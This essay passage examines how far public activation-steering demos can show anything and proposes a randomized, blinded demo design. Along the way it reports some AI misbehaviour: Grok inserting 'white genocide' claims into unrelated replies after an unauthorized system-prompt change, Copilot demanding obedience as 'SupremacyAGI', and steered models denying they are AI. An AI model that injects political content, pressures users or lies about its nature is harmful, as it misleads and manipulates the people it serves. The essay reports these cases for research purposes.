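Visitors who try a tool themselves avoid the sharing bias, but a few tries leave a lot of uncertainty. If they run 20 typical prompts and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% by the usual 95% standard (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers reduce this uncertainty by running many prompts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they steered one neuron that helps a model name state capitals, at strengths from 0 to 2, across a set of questions. In most cases they could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. A demo with only the Texas question would have shown the flip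 but not how often it happens.

### Prompts, real tasks and time

None of the four demos has a prompting baseline, so they cannot show that steering beats a written instruction. This matters because AxBench and most other comparisons with prompting did not favour steering. Visitors to a demo may also credit steering with a behaviour that a one-sentence prompt would have produced. Golden Gate Claude's fixation seemed remarkable partly because few people had seen what an ordinary chatbot does when told to be obsessed with a bridge.

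Demos show even less about usefulness, because most visitors come to play. Chawla and Dhiman included one arithmetic question, 9 times 6, among their social prompts. The unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials, and the characters with a random neuron pushed did so in eight of nine. The character steered to be distant answered correctly in one of three trials at the lower strength and two of three at the higher. In the other trials it avoided the question, with replies such as "Who cares about math".

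That is a tiny sample, but it shows how the result depends on the setting. When the researchers removed the character prompt and gave the same steered model six ordinary assistant tasks, raters scored its task completion at 3.97 out of 5, against 4.06 without steering. A visitor who tried only one setting would have got the wrong idea about the other. Visitors chatting about feelings or bridges may also miss some side effects. For example, according to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, Anthropic found that steering a trained model away from undesirable traits made it less intelligent.

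Informal demos are even less able to show effects over weeks. Users' reactions to a one-day demo reflect novelty as much as anything else. With longer use, people might learn what each slider position means and get better results, or get bored and go back to typing. They might also stop checking the replies, which would make a steered model's factual errors more dangerous to them than to a first-time visitor who expects something strange. Participant studies don't show these effects either, since DimSteer's measured one session per interface.

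### Grok in May 2025

So far the model in question was known to be steered. When it isn't, people may read steering into behaviour that has another cause.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics and got a reply about "white genocide" instead. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted.

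Kellogg, who posts about AI on the social network Bluesky, took Grok's obsession for "Golden Gate Claude style feature boosting in the wild". Five hours later, Kellogg wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation" and urged readers to compare Grok's replies with Anthropic's description of the bridge model. The guess was reasonable, because Grok behaved much like the bridge model and, as Kellogg pointed out, this kind of steering takes only a day or two to set up.

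xAI gave a different explanation late the next day. In the statement that 404 Media added to its article, the company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, according to xAI, someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, and that the company had reversed the change. On this account, somebody had typed an instruction, and no one had touched the activations.

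xAI itself attributed Grok's behaviour to a changed prompt. Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports, but prompts published afterwards don't prove what was running that morning. Two months later, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) still asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the 14 May update. Even so, a changed prompt is an ordinary explanation that accounts for everything people saw, and there is no public evidence of steering.

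The replies could not settle the question because both mechanisms would produce a fixation, and reading the replies closely doesn't help much. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered sensibly about the streaming service, then added a separate paragraph about South Africa. That looks more like a model following an instruction, and it resembles the perfunctory mentions that the builder of the Eiffel Tower demo got from a prompted model. But Grok's reply about a pitcher's earnings ignored the question completely, as Golden Gate Claude sometimes did.

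The same problem affects claims about a model's identity. One of Lu and colleagues' steered models, playing an engineer, denied being a large language model, and thousands of the replies on Neuron Personas make similar claims. *What am I if not an AI* describes producing this behaviour by fine-tuning. The experimenter trained two small models on about 200 identity questions, with a reward that depended mostly on how they referred to themselves as AI, and one then described itself as the same person in every run. A prompt can cause it too. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that in February 2024 a user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and Copilot began to insist on the name and demand obedience. Microsoft patched this within days.

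Visitors to a demo can also make the opposite mistake. Because they know that steering is involved, they may blame it for everything odd unless they can see an ordinary model's reply for comparison.

After working out how the supposed steering would have functioned, Kellogg also wrote, "i never could figure out how to use it to perform tasks better". This is one person's experience, but it is about something Kellogg had tried, unlike the diagnosis of Grok.

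### A demo that would yield evidence

A public demo could answer most of these questions and still be almost as fun. Suppose its makers want to know whether steering can make a model explain school subjects in a patient, encouraging tone without making the explanations worse.

The demo site would randomly assign each visitor to one of three versions of the same model: one with a steering vector for patience, one with a written instruction to be patient, and one with neither. The interface would look identical in all three, and visitors would learn which version they had only at the end. The plain version matters because a helpful chatbot may already be patient enough. The people writing the instruction should get as much time and as many practice questions as the people tuning the vector, so that the demo compares the methods rather than the effort put into them. Both groups should finish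 before the site opens.

A fourth version could push the activations equally far in a random direction, as Chawla and Dhiman did with random neurons. This would show whether the patience vector has any effect that a random push does not.

Each visitor would begin with a task that the makers set in advance, such as getting the model to explain the moon's phases in a way a nervous ten-year-old could follow. To match the definition of control, the scoring should count a reply as a success if it has the requested tone, gets the astronomy right, answers the question and stays within the requested length. Some tasks should require combinations that are hard to achieve together, such as more formal but shorter. Others should require the model to drop the tone halfway through, since an effect that a user can't switch off is not fully under the user's control.

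Raters who don't know which version wrote a reply would then score it. One group could judge tone and another could check only the facts. A heavily steered reply may reveal its version by its style, so both groups could also guess the version, which would let the makers report how well the blinding worked. Raters need the option of calling two replies equal. Chawla and Dhiman's blind human comparison supported their result when the reviewer saw a difference, but many pairs seemed about the same. They had individual records from only one reviewer and a second-hand report that two colleagues agreed, so the makers of a larger demo should keep and publish every rating.

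The site should ask for consent to publish anonymised logs before it assigns a version. If it asked afterwards, visitors annoyed by one version might refuse more often, which would make that version look better in the published logs than it was. People who decline could still play, and the makers would report how many declined.

The logs also have to include people who give up. Suppose 100 visitors get the steered version, 40 leave after a garbled reply, and 54 of the remaining 60 succeed. Another 100 get the prompted version, all of them stay, and 80 succeed. Among visitors who finished, the success rate is 90% with steering and 80% with prompting. A prospective user needs the rates among everyone who started, which are 54% with steering and 80% with prompting.

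The number of visitors required is modest. To detect a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each version needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. For success rates of 60% and 70%, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 per version and about 1,060 for the three main versions. A difference between 50% and 70% would need only about 90 per version. Recruiting hundreds of people for a laboratory study would be expensive, but a popular demo might get them in an afternoon.

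After the set task, visitors could chat freely, and the site would log these sessions separately. Free chat brought out some of Golden Gate Claude's oddest failures, which a task designer probably wouldn't have thought to test for. Researchers could turn the best discoveries from the logged sessions into set tasks for the next group of visitors and count how often each failure recurs.

To learn about longer use, the makers could invite some visitors to use the same version for a month of real homework or writing. They would need to record whether people came back, still noticed errors in week four, and, if they had a slider, were still moving it.
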